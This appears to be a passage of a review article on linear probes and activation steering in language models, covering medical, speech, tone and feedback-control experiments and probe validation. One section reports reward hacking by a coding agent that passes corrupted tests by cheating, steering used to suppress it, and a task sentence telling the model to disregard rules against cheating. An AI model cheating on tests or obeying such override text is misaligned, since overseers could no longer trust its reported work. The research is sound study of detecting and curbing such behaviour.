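AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested both detection and steering in Gemma-2 models. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the mean difference detected concepts best, but prompting steered the models better than every method that edits hidden states. Editing hidden states can therefore improve on the unsteered model and still work less well than prompting.

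### Medical questions

The most thorough failed trial is in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. It used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning step by step. The paper focuses on wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least six of the ten attempts. It calls these errors *overthinking*, and they made up 31% of all wrong answers. They look like good candidates for steering because the model can evidently find the right answer.

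A linear probe on the last token of the finished response separated correct answers from overthinking errors with 81.5% accuracy. A probe for telling overthinking errors from other errors was less accurate, at 71.6%. Always guessing the more common class would have given 66.7%, and the probe recognised only 34% of the overthinking errors.

The steering tests used up to 1,273 new questions. At a strength of 1.5, the push was about 17% as long as the hidden state. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with an unsteered run, and the p-value, which is the probability of a change at least this large if steering had no effect:

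| Direction added | Strength | Change (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference matched to the type of error | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Mean difference matched to the type of error | 3.0 | +0.2 | 0.95 |
| Mean difference shared by all types of error | 1.5 | −12.1 | below 0.001 |
| Probe weights shared by all types of error | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.81 |
| Probe weights shared by all types of error | 1.5 | −3.0 | 0.04 |
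| Weights of the overthinking probe | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| Weights of the overthinking probe | 3.0 | −3.8 | 0.01 |

No setting reliably raised accuracy, and the strongest steering along probe weights lowered it. Steering still changed many answers. In the top row, steering along the mean difference corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17.4% of the right ones. Since the unsteered model was right on 65.1% of the questions, that comes to about 142 corrections and 144 new errors. Some of these changes are random, because the model sampled its answers. Accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% across unsteered runs.

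A small benefit remains possible. The 95% confidence interval for the top row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, and the paper estimates the power of each test at only about 20%. It argues that the lack of a reliable gain across all 29 settings is conclusive. However, the settings shared the same questions and used related directions, so they provide much weaker evidence than 29 independent tests would. Nine settings in a Qwen model gave changes between −0.9 and +0.8 points, which makes a large missed benefit less likely.

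The paper tested its steering code on refusals to check that it worked. The unsteered Llama model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests, and the best setting raised this to 9. Steering towards compliance changed nothing. The control shows that the code can affect behaviour, but the effect was modest.

Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.01), so the direction does affect the model's answers. On a subset of 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Removing each of ten random directions lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points, and the average change was zero.

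The paper attributes the result to overlap between the overthinking direction and computation the model needs for the task. As evidence, it reports that only 12% of the overthinking direction is distinct from the average direction for errors, compared with 99.9% of the refusal direction. This comparison is uneven because refusal did not contribute to that average. With refusal included, the figures are 34% for overthinking and 85% for refusal, a much smaller gap.

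Steering that depended on the hidden state did slightly better than adding the probe's direction. In the paper, a small non-linear network was trained to move the hidden states of overthinking errors towards the average state of correct answers. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), with 140 corrections and 104 new errors. Using a probe to pick the best of ten finished answers raised accuracy by 5.3 points, to 70.7%, although a simple majority vote reached 72.7%. The probe was therefore useful for selecting answers, even though steering with its direction did not help.

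### A looped model

Kirin's unsuccessful steering tests, mentioned in the first section, are much weaker evidence. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for every token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe on its hidden states predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. But Kirin took the steering directions from older probes, so this figure doesn't apply to those directions.

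The seven choices of direction were:

- the weights of a probe
- the same direction rescaled to the typical size of the hidden states
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score
- the output of a small network derived from a classifier
- the output of a network trained to raise the logit of the right answer
- the output of a network trained by reinforcement learning to earn a reward for success

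Kirin tested each of the first three on six tasks per setting. The reinforcement-learning network had the largest test of the seven, with four answers to each of 12 tasks. The success rate was 47.9% (23 of 48 answers) with the network's push, 45.8% (22) with a random push of the same size and 43.8% (21) without steering. Even if all 48 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two of these rates would extend about 20 points either way, so a useful improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

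The changes to the hidden state were also tiny. Directions of length 1 changed each number in it by about 0.0003 on average, and the rescaled directions by up to 0.016. The software added the directions only at the last token of the prompt, and their effect lasted for about 32 tokens.

A later experiment, on 90 logic questions with four answers to each, tried and failed to train the model to respond to a direction. But in the original model, without that training, success rose from 50.8% to 55.3% when the fixed direction was added. Kirin gives no confidence interval for this difference, which may be due to chance. The looped-model results therefore leave open whether steering could help this model.

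### Speech recognition

Speech recognition models make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to narrow these gaps by pushing the hidden states of a group with more errors towards those of a group with fewer. They tested three models (Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2) on recordings from two public collections. They measured success by the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

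Linear probes identified speakers' recorded sex or gender very well, with macro-F1 scores (performance averaged over the classes) of 0.92 to 0.94 at the best layer of each model, compared with 0.50 for chance. Accent scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with about 0.19 for chance, and age scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.40, compared with about 0.20 for chance.

After a broad search, Bourrel and colleagues repeated 22 settings that had shown promising results. The error rate fell in 18 of them, and in nine the 95% interval excluded zero. Every improvement was smaller than 0.7 percentage points. The largest, measured on 36 recordings, lowered HuBERT's error rate for Spanish speakers from 11.96% to 11.27%, which closed about 8% of the gap with English speakers. The improvements are probably overestimates because the team chose the settings based on their earlier results. The team also did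 not compare the probe directions with random ones.

Two pushes along probe weights show how little the internal change reveals about recognition. Both moved male speakers towards female ones:

| Model | Classed as female at the next layer | Classed as female at the last layer | Change in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 5.5% → 99.9% | 5.1% → 96.5% | −0.24 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 8.1% → 99.9% | 39.7% → 40.6% | +0.12 |

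In Wav2Vec2, the later layers removed almost all of the shift. The small increase in errors could be due to chance, but a near-perfect shift at the next layer clearly had no substantial benefit. In Whisper, the shift persisted to the last layer, but the benefit was still only a quarter of a point.

Bourrel and colleagues also asked whether the layer with the most accurate probe is the best layer to steer. They compared each layer's probe accuracy with the largest error reduction that steering achieved there at any strength. For sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation ρ was 0.004, and the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. For age in HuBERT, ρ was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. Both correlations come from steering with the mean difference, so they bear on which layer to steer, not on whether probe weights make good directions. When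 steering used probe weights, the correlation was −0.29 for Whisper, which could be chance, and 0.51 for age in HuBERT in the other collection of recordings.

The two models may differ because Whisper had only a small gap to reduce. Its error rates for men and women differed by 0.8 points, while HuBERT's rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9 points. If no layer offers much improvement, the ranking of layers is mostly noise and is unlikely to correlate with probe accuracy. Whisper's near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that probe accuracy is useless for choosing a layer.

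### Steering a model's tone

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, report the clearest success. They built probes for four attitudes (happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, impulsive or planning) in eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To get examples, they told each model to adopt one attitude or its opposite while it answered 20 to 24 neutral questions.

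Each probe direction was the difference between the two class means, with each coordinate divided by its within-class variance. This method ignores covariances between coordinates, so it can't cancel shared noise as the Fisher discriminant does. These directions may therefore be closer to the mean difference than an ordinary probe's weights are.

The probes separated 40 held-out texts well. The average scores for the two attitudes differed by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.86 and almost 1 if the scores are normally distributed. Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer with the largest gap on these same texts, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

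To test steering, Martorell and Bianchi had the models answer 20 user messages twice, once with a push towards an attitude and once with a push towards its opposite. They spread each push over five layers and applied it at every token. Another language model then judged, for example, which answer sounded happier. They repeated this at three strengths, set separately for each model and attitude so that the text stayed well formed.

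The judge picked the intended answer in 63% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and attitude, with a median of 82%. Its accuracy rose with steering strength in 30 of the 32 pairs of model and attitude. The two exceptions were impulsivity in the smallest Llama model and in Qwen. When neither answer was steered, the judge's choices were close to chance, as expected.

Each strength had only 20 comparisons per pair, but the small samples matter little here because the effects were large and appeared in all eight models. The test's design is a bigger limitation, because the judge never saw a steered answer next to an ordinary one, did not grade whether the answers were still helpful, and saw no answers steered along random directions. Martorell and Bianchi used random directions only in a separate experiment that asked two Llama models to rate their own attitudes from 0 to 9. In four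 of eight cases, the probe direction shifted the rating more than any of the 20 random directions did.

Better probes did not consistently give better control. Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between how well a probe separated the held-out texts and how often the judge picked the intended answer was about 0.35, calculated from the published figures. Much of this correlation comes from differences between attitudes. For happiness, the judge picked the intended answer 52 times out of 60 with the probe that had the widest separation, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 56 times with the probe that had the narrowest, in Qwen.

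### Which behaviours respond to steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered with mean differences at layer 15 and did not train any probes. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. As a comparison, Bas and Novak asked the same model in plain words to play the role:

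| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. The scores for public figures fit this account. The formatting results fit it less well, because the model responded to steering towards double spacing but not reliably to steering towards capital letters, though neither requires much knowledge. The trial also used a single layer, so another layer might have worked better for some roles.

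Steering also made the answers less relevant and less coherent. Their average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and their average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all the trials, and both scores fell steadily as steering grew stronger, so a carefully chosen strength would do less damage. Steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points compared with prompting, but part of this rise may reflect the loss of coherence rather than control over hallucination, because incoherent text is likely to contain false statements.

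Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (the correlation over the 50 behaviours was −0.045). They sometimes describe this separation as a distance between hidden states and sometimes as a difference in the examples' behaviour scores. Neither is a measure of probe accuracy, so the result bears only indirectly on whether accurate probes steer well.

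### Why the results differ

The trials differ in so many ways that the concept alone can't explain their results:

| Trial | Where the push acted | Measure of success | Cases per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* | One to five layers, during the whole response | Correct option | Up to 1,273 questions |
| Kirin | One layer, last token of the prompt | Correct answer | Mostly 6 to 12 tasks |
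| Bourrel and colleagues | One layer, whole recording | Word error rate | 36 to 779 recordings |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Five layers, every token | Judge's choice between opposite pushes | 20 pairs of answers |
| Bas and Novak | One layer | Judge's score for the behaviour | 1,000 prompts |

Whether steering works probably depends most on the concept being steered. Happier answers resemble one another whatever the question is, so steering in the same direction can help with all of them, but the correct option in a medical exam varies by question. In the medical trial, steered answers tended to concentrate on a single letter, which made up 33% to 52% of them. In the speech trial, the researchers wanted to improve transcription, but the probe measured how much a recording resembled a woman's voice, and that resemblance can increase without making the recording easier to transcribe.

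The measures also differ greatly in sensitivity. A judge who compares outputs steered in opposite directions can notice a slight change in tone, but exam accuracy changes only when the model selects a different option. The likelihood-based measure that Sadeghi and Becker used would also detect changes too small to alter the model's selection.

Differences in layer and position may explain some failures. The medical paper's test on TruthfulQA used the same code and steered at the layer where true and false answers were furthest apart, which was the very end of the model. Accuracy on 417 questions rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, which could be due to chance. Inference-time intervention had a much larger effect on the same benchmark by steering selected attention heads, although that effect was measured on free-form answers. Choosing the layer by separation may have been a mistake, since the best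 layers for reading and steering were far apart in Whisper too.

Only the medical trial is strong evidence of failure, and it mainly rules out large gains from fixed pushes at the layers and strengths tested. It comes closest to isolating the effect of the concept because it steered both refusals and exam answers in the same model with the same code. But the refusal test used later layers and strengths of 2 to 6, while most of the medical tests used middle layers and strengths of 3 or less.

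## Does reading the probe at every step and adjusting the push help?

Most of the trials above used a push of fixed strength, whatever the model was writing. *Feedback control* instead repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with a target, and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. For a language model, the measurement can be a probe's score for the latest token, and the correction is a change to the hidden state.

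Adjusting the push often reduces the damage from steering, because it leaves many hidden states unchanged. There is less evidence that it changes behaviour more than a well-chosen constant push does. Adjusting the push also depends more on the probe, because an error in the probe's score affects the size of the push.

### Measuring and pushing are separate choices

A controller needs one direction for measuring, u, and one for pushing, v. If both have length 1 and the score is x = u·h, a push of strength s changes the score to

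x + s(u·v)

When the two directions are the same, the score changes by exactly s. In the earlier two-number example, if a controller measured with the probe and pushed along the mean difference, u·v would be only 0.11, so it would need a push of length 9 to raise the score by 1.

The probe and the push don't have to use the same direction. A controller can measure with the best detector and push along a direction that changes behaviour, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments with agents, where the two steps could happen at different layers.

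The software should read each hidden state before pushing it. If it reads and pushes at a single layer, the push can change the probe's score at the next token only by changing which token the model chooses, because the layers that compute this score never receive the pushed state. With pushes at several layers, the probes at later layers read states that earlier pushes have already changed.

### Four rules for setting the push

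In these formulas, x is the current score, the same direction v serves for measuring and pushing, and τ is a threshold:

- A **constant push** adds the same amount to every token: h′ = h + sv. The score becomes x + s.
- A **cap** removes only the excess above the threshold: h′ = h − max(0, x − τ)v. The score becomes the smaller of x and τ. A *floor* does the same for scores that are too low.
- A **gate** switches a push of fixed strength on and off: h′ = h + sv if x > τ, and otherwise h′ = h.
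- A **proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller** computes the strength from the error e, which is the target minus the score: s = K_P·e + K_I·(sum of all errors so far) + K_D·(change in e since the last step).

Suppose the score measures an unwanted behaviour and five tokens score 1, 3, −2, 6 and 2:

| Rule | Scores after the push | Total length of the pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push of −1 | 0, 2, −3, 5, 1 | 5 |
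| Cap at 2 | 1, 2, −2, 2, 2 | 5 |
| Gate at 2 with a push of −2.5 | 1, 0.5, −2, 3.5, 2 | 5 |
| Constant push of −4 | −3, −1, −6, 2, −2 | 20 |

The first three rules move the hidden states by the same total distance, but only the cap brings the highest score down to 2. A constant push needs four times the total distance to do that. The cap is therefore efficient if the behaviour comes from brief spikes in the score, but a constant push may work better if the behaviour comes from a slight shift in every token. The example treats the five scores as fixed, but in real text the first push could change all the later tokens.

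The three terms of a PID controller deal with different problems. The proportional term responds to the current error, but on its own it usually leaves the score short of the target. Suppose the score drifts down by 1 at each step and the controller pushes it up by half the error. The two effects balance when the score is 2 below the target, and it stays there. The integral term keeps growing while an error persists, so it can close this gap, but the accumulated push can then carry the score past the target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces the overshoot.

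### Setting the push from the probe's score

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) keeps probe scores between a floor and a cap. At each chosen layer, a probe estimates an attribute such as toxicity for the token being generated. LiSeCo intervenes only if the estimate is outside this range, using the shortest-push formula described earlier to move it to the nearest edge. The probes' validation accuracy was about 90% for toxicity and 80% for sentiment in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

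Cheng and Amo Alonso call this control rather than steering because it guarantees where the hidden state ends up. To extend the guarantee to the text, they must assume that a function gives the output's attribute, such as toxicity, from the hidden state at each layer. They describe this assumption as rather strict. In their experiments, LiSeCo reduced toxic and negative text about as well as competing methods. Its text was also the most natural as measured by *perplexity*, which reflects how improbable a text is under another language model.

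MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which Anna Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to a probe that predicts the model's own errors. It finds the shortest push v that satisfies

p̂(h + v) ≤ α

where p̂ is the predicted error and α a calibrated limit. The push grows with the predicted error and is zero below the limit. According to *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), MERA raised accuracy more than several baselines, including a constant mean-difference push, but it is mainly suited to tasks with labelled answers rather than open-ended text.

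*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compares MERA with its own method of varying the strength of the push, testing how well each reduces toxicity without lowering accuracy on MMLU. MERA did better than ordinary inference-time intervention in every model. When the paper's method was applied to inference-time intervention, MERA matched it in a small Gemma model but did worse in the others, especially two Qwen models. Both methods adapt the push, so how a method converts scores into strengths matters.

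### Steering only where a signal fires

The case for gating is clearest when constant steering does a lot of damage. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many separate features. The researchers raised one feature linked to refusal, either on every prompt or only on prompts that a classifier had labelled unsafe:

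| Steering | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Only on prompts labelled unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

The gate kept almost three quarters of the increase in refusals and avoided nearly all the damage. Gating was easy here, though, because the prompt alone shows whether a request is unsafe.

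A probe can be a much worse signal when it has to judge an unfinished answer. In the medical trial of *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the gate was on at almost every token, although the unsteered model got 60% of the 300 test questions right. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 still left steering on at 61% of tokens, and this setting corrected 35 answers and spoiled 31. A version that scaled the push corrected 45 and spoiled 37, a difference that chance could easily produce.

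Sadeghi and Becker tested a gate with a more modest aim: making models say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. They had each model answer 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset six times, first by always picking the most likely token and then five times by sampling. An *uncertain error* was a wrong first answer that appeared again in at most two of the five samples, when none of the six answers was correct.

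The experiment used one direction for measuring and another for pushing. A probe at the last token of the question estimated whether any of the six answers would be correct. If its score exceeded a threshold, the software pushed the hidden states along the mean difference between questions without and with a correct answer. Sadeghi and Becker set the threshold so that the probe would flag about 10% of the questions that the model answered correctly. They also used a simpler gate, the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer, with a threshold chosen the same way.

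The first number in each cell below is the rise in abstentions on uncertain errors, and the second is the rise on questions the model had answered correctly, both in percentage points:

| Model | Always steer | Probe gate | Entropy gate | Weaker constant push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4 / 7.5 | 28.9 / 2.5 | 40.0 / 3.4 | 24.9 / 2.5 |
| Qwen | 30.1 / 3.0 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 22.8 / 1.3 | 12.2 / 0.8 |
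| Gemma | 18.3 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 0.6 | 15.0 / 0.6 |

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided that a gate would pass if it kept at least 80% of the benefit of constant steering and lost no more than half as many correct answers. The probe gate passed only in Qwen, where it kept 84% of the benefit and lost 29% as many correct answers. The entropy gate passed only in Llama, where the figures were 90% and 46%. In Gemma, constant steering lost five correct answers out of 644 and each gate lost four, so one question could have changed whether a gate passed.

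The last column, which is more informative than the verdicts, shows a constant push weakened until it lost as many correct answers as the probe gate. The probe gate produced more useful abstentions than this weakened push in all three models, and twice as many in Qwen, so gating did more than reduce the overall amount of steering. But entropy, which needs no labelled data, was about as good a signal as the probe. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) describes a method that selects tokens by entropy alone, and also uses entropy to train the probe that supplies the steering direction.

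Steering towards "unknown" hardly ever produced a correct answer, and a random push produced about as many corrections. The experiment supports selective steering, but it does not test feedback during generation because the probe ran only once per question, before the answer began.

### Capping a reward-hacking direction

*Reward hacking* means earning a good score without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress it in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model working as a programming agent. They used tasks with deliberately corrupted tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They also used the original versions to check whether steering harmed the model's ability to program.

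To find a direction, the team compared passages of the model's reasoning in which it decided to cheat with passages in which it declined to. They took the average hidden state of each kind relative to the rest of the reasoning, and subtracted one from the other. During the tests, the software read and pushed along this direction at layer 35, for every token of reasoning. Each row covers 60 runs on corrupted tasks and 60 on the originals:

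| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honest work | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Constant push of −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Constant push of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The drop from 27% to 3% or less is too large to be chance. With 60 runs, the differences of a few points in the last column are not meaningful, so none of these settings clearly reduced capability. However, a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

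The cap had no visible advantage over a constant push. Both nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved about as many of the original tasks with either. The best result came from a constant push along a different direction, which the team had optimised to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely. With that push, the model never cheated and solved 82% of the original tasks. A cap may still be safer on other kinds of work because it leaves low-scoring tokens alone, but this experiment does not show that.

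Written rules in the prompt worked as well as steering until the researchers added a sentence to the task telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. That sentence undid most of the improvement from the rules. The researchers did not report the same test for steering.

Pushing the model away from cheating along this direction also pushes it towards finishing, because the passages in which it declined to cheat often came just before it submitted its work. Some runs may have ended honestly because the push made the model stop before it had worked out how to cheat.

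### Feedback across layers

The word "feedback" in a method's name does not always mean that the software reads the current text. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply the PID formula from one layer to the next. Their error at layer k is r(k), the mean difference between prompts with the desired property and prompts without it. The push at that layer is

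K_P·r(k) + K_I·(r(0) + … + r(k − 1)) + K_D·(r(k) − r(k − 1))

In the main version, they compute each r(k) after applying the pushes at earlier layers, so the later pushes correct what remains after the earlier ones. But they do this in advance, on training prompts. During generation, the software adds the resulting vectors regardless of what the model is writing.

Nguyen and colleagues show that ordinary mean-difference steering is a proportional controller and leaves a lasting error when the layers keep disturbing the hidden states. An integral term, which adds up past errors, cancels only the part of the disturbance that a push can reproduce after passing through the layer, and the rest remains whatever the controller's settings.

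On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama-3-8B. With only the proportional term, the shares fell to 0.7% and 1.2%. The extra terms made a small difference, about as large as the variation between runs. MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.3% in Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% in Llama.

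### Feedback from a robot's movements

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) used a physical measurement as feedback instead of a probe. They steered OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, to make the arm move higher or faster while it completed its task. At each step, a PID controller compared the arm's height or speed with a target and set the activation of ten neurons linked to words such as "up" and "forward".

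Without steering, the arm completed an average of 71.4% of the tasks across four sets. A strong constant activation cut this to 27.4% in the height experiment and 1.8% in the speed experiment. With the PID controller, the success rates were 71% and 72.5%, respectively.

However, the controller barely changed the arm's movements. In all four sets, the average height was within 1% of the unsteered value and the average speed within 4%. A weak constant activation preserved success about equally well, at 70.8% and 71.6%. Even the strong activation did not raise the arm's average height, so the chosen neurons were probably a poor means of lifting it, and an accurate probe cannot make up for that.

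Feedback worked better on a second collection of tasks, BridgeData V2. The main measure of height, which combines how far and how long the arm stays above a threshold, rose from 39.2 to 47.3 with feedback and to 48.0 with the strong constant activation. Success rose from 40% to 46% with feedback but fell to 12.5% with the constant activation. For speed, feedback achieved only about a quarter of the constant activation's increase, again without harming success.

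### Feedback across tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built a controller that does follow the text as the model writes it. The strength of the push is constant, and the controller sets the probability of applying it to each token. The software projects the hidden state onto a direction built from sparse-autoencoder features, rescales the result to a score, and subtracts that score from a target to get the error e. It also keeps a running average ē of recent errors, in which older ones gradually lose weight. The probability of a push is

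p₀ + κ_P·e + κ_I·ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The base rate p₀ is tuned so that the controller steers a chosen share of tokens. A single low score briefly raises the probability of steering, and a long run of low scores keeps it high.

Eshraghi and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness in a Gemma model and a Llama model. They compared several ways of choosing which tokens to steer, keeping the direction, strength and share of tokens the same. When only a small share could be steered, steering the tokens their controller chose had two to three times the effect of steering tokens chosen at random or by entropy. For the two emotions, steering about half the tokens had around 90% of the effect of steering all of them.

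The controller also reduced fluency less. Steering every token against toxicity raised Gemma's perplexity on ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2. With half the tokens steered, perplexity was 30.2 when they were chosen at random and 23.9 when the controller chose them. A simpler rule that steered the lowest-scoring tokens, without any memory, reached 24.5. Remembering earlier scores therefore added little to the fluency benefit of reading the current one.

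The paper includes a proof that the loop is stable, meaning that the average error settles at a fixed value instead of growing or swinging ever more widely. The proof assumes that the next score is

φ·(current score) + (1 − φ)·c + g·(1 if the software pushed, otherwise 0) + noise

Here φ is how much of the score carries over between tokens, c is the score's usual level without steering, and g is the effect of a push. The loop is stable if all three stay constant throughout the text, the noise averages zero and has limited variance, the calculated probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, and κ_P and κ_I are small enough relative to φ and g. Eshraghi and colleagues state that this is not a worst-case guarantee for real generation, where a single word such as "not" can change the effect of every later push.

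Stability doesn't mean reaching the target either. In this model, the average error settles at

((1 − φ)(target − c) − g·p₀) / (1 − φ + g(κ_P + κ_I))

With φ = 0.5, c = 0, g = 1, p₀ = 0.2 and a target of 1, the error is 0.6 if the controller doesn't use the scores. It falls to 0.43 with κ_P = 0.2, and to 0.3 when κ_I = 0.3 is added. The integral term reduces the error but never eliminates it, because old errors fade from the running average.

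### A wrong measurement held at its target

Feedback doesn't correct the probe's own errors, just as a thermostat above a radiator switches the heating off when its corner is warm, even if the rest of the room is cold. If the score equals the true quality plus an error b, a controller that holds the score at a target T holds the quality at T − b. A proportional controller may stop short of this point, but an integral term keeps adjusting the push until the score equals T. Better control of the score therefore brings the quality closer to T − b, rather than to T.

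The push also tends to change whatever part of the score is easiest to change. Suppose a truthfulness probe responds equally to truth and to a confident tone, and each unit of push adds 0.1 to truth and 0.9 to confidence. To raise the score by 2, the controller applies two units. The error is then zero, but truth has risen by only 0.2 and confidence by 1.8. The model may now write that the capital of Australia is "undoubtedly Sydney", and the controller will not correct it.

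Reading the score more often does not help, because every reading contains the same error. The score can reach its target even if the text lacks the intended property. In the robot experiments, the sensor measured the arm's actual height, so a reading at the target meant the arm was at that height.

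## How can a probe be tested before it is used for control?

A researcher can start with tests that need only stored hidden states, which are easier to run, and move on to steering if the probe passes. Skipping these tests makes steering results hard to interpret. For example, if a truthfulness probe has actually learned to estimate answer length, a failed steering test is not evidence about truth.

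### Simple baselines and control tasks

A probe is worth using only if it beats signals that are easier to get, such as an answer's length or the probability the model gave to its tokens. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested linear probes trained to predict a model's next-token prediction error. In GPT-2, the rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29 after controlling for the model's highest next-token probability and the magnitude of the hidden state vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. Prediction error depends directly on token probabilities, so a probe for truth may overlap less with these simpler signals.

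A probe can also score well by memorising. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same type on meaningless labels. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

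| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe's extra 0.1 points are therefore no reason to prefer it.

Control tasks can also mislead, because a high score does not always mean that the probe learned the random labels without help from the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random parts of speech, and argues that the hidden states may contain what a probe needs to learn such labels.

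For a truthfulness probe, a more useful control shuffles the labels within groups of similar answers. Suppose half the answers are long, and 70% of the long ones but only 30% of the short ones are true. A probe that detects only length has an AUROC of 0.70. Shuffling the labels among answers of similar length leaves that score at 0.70, so a probe trained on the real labels has to score clearly higher. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among hidden states from the same position in a model's reasoning, because early states led to right answers more often than later ones. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so they had learned more than position.

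### Removing the direction

Good selectivity shows that the information is in the hidden state, but not that the model relies on it. To test that, a researcher can remove the probe direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If p is the probe direction scaled to length 1, the software replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h·p)p

which sets the reading along p to zero. A 2026 proposal would make this a routine check for safety probes, alongside detection and steering.

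Removing a probe's direction from a model often has little effect on its behavior. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes that predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred better than the models' own stated choices did. They then removed the probe direction from the last token's hidden state after every layer, in five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The F1 score of the models' stated choices, which combines precision and recall, changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. They took this as evidence that the models do not use these directions to judge answers. They also suggested that many different directions might classify the answers equally well, and that their probes had found only one.

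That second explanation makes the test inconclusive. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the hidden state stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy, even though the information is still there, and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y. Jiang also removed the probe direction in small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A new probe trained after the removal was almost always as accurate as the original.

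The remedy is to remove a direction, train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats guessing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this method to BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94% before any removal:

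| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions |
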